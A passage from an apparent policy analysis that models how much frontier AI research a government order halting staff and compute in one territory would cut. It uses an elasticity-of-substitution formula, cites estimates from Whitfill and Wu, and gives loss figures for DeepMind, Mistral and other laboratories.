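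A laboratory that lost two days would stay two days behind its own schedule, though those two days would represent more and more progress if research was speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raises research productivity by around 9 per cent, and that the gain would have to be 15 per cent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They stress that their calculation is rough and that the effect has been getting stronger.

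### When people or chips are a bottleneck

The formula's main weakness is that it adds the loss through people to the loss through compute, as if each could continue usefully without the other. A team can't test its ideas without chips, and if nobody is there to choose the experiments, a cluster may run the wrong ones for a month.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the two have to be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1 they can replace each other fairly easily. If H is the share of human direction that remains after the order, 1 − p(1 − r), and C is the share of compute that remains, 1 − k(1 − m), then the research that continues is

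**[a·H^ρ + (1 − a)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

When σ is infinitely large, ρ is 1 and this becomes the simple formula. When σ is 0, research falls to the smaller of H and C.

The evidence on σ is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute can replace people and gave a σ of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full scale became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for that, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and large experiments can't replace each other at all.

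The researchers had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. They don't claim to know which version is right. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, for the slightly different question of how well the AI labour that chips provide can make up for a shortage of human labour.

For the laboratory in the first example, the results are as follows.

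| σ | Research lost, a = 0.5 | Research lost, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 7.75% | 1.95% |
| 2.58 | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.61 | 8.2% | 2.1% |
| 0 | 15% | 15% |

Because the order removes only a small part of each input, the simple formula is accurate enough unless σ is close to zero. When σ is zero, the loss doubles for a = 0.5, and more automation no longer reduces it. The laboratory then loses 15 per cent of its research because it loses 15 per cent of its human direction, even if people do only a tenth of the work.

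Something similar can happen in Tadepalli's model without such an extreme value. As long as some tasks need people, research can't exceed a ceiling proportional to the number of human researchers, however many agents there are. Agents would make each researcher far more productive, but a laboratory near that ceiling would lose research almost in proportion to the people it lost. Automation therefore weakens an order on staff only if agents learn to work without human direction. If they only do more of the work between human decisions, halting the people who make those decisions could still be effective.

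The central estimate for the joint order is a loss of 3.1 per cent of the world's research. This rises to 3.3 per cent with a σ of 0.61 and to 5.3 per cent with a σ of 0. If σ is 0 and nobody can take over or move any work, the loss would be 10.4 per cent. If the shares of staff and compute in the territory are also at their highest, DeepMind would lose 56 per cent of its research, the other four American laboratories 8.5 per cent and Mistral all of it. This gives an upper bound of 18 per cent of the world's frontier research.

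The loss could exceed 18 per cent only if a laboratory depended completely on one team in the territory. If DeepMind could do nothing without its London team, its whole 21 per cent would stop and the total loss would be 27 per cent. Such dependence was never very likely, and it has become less likely since the people who run Gemini moved to California.
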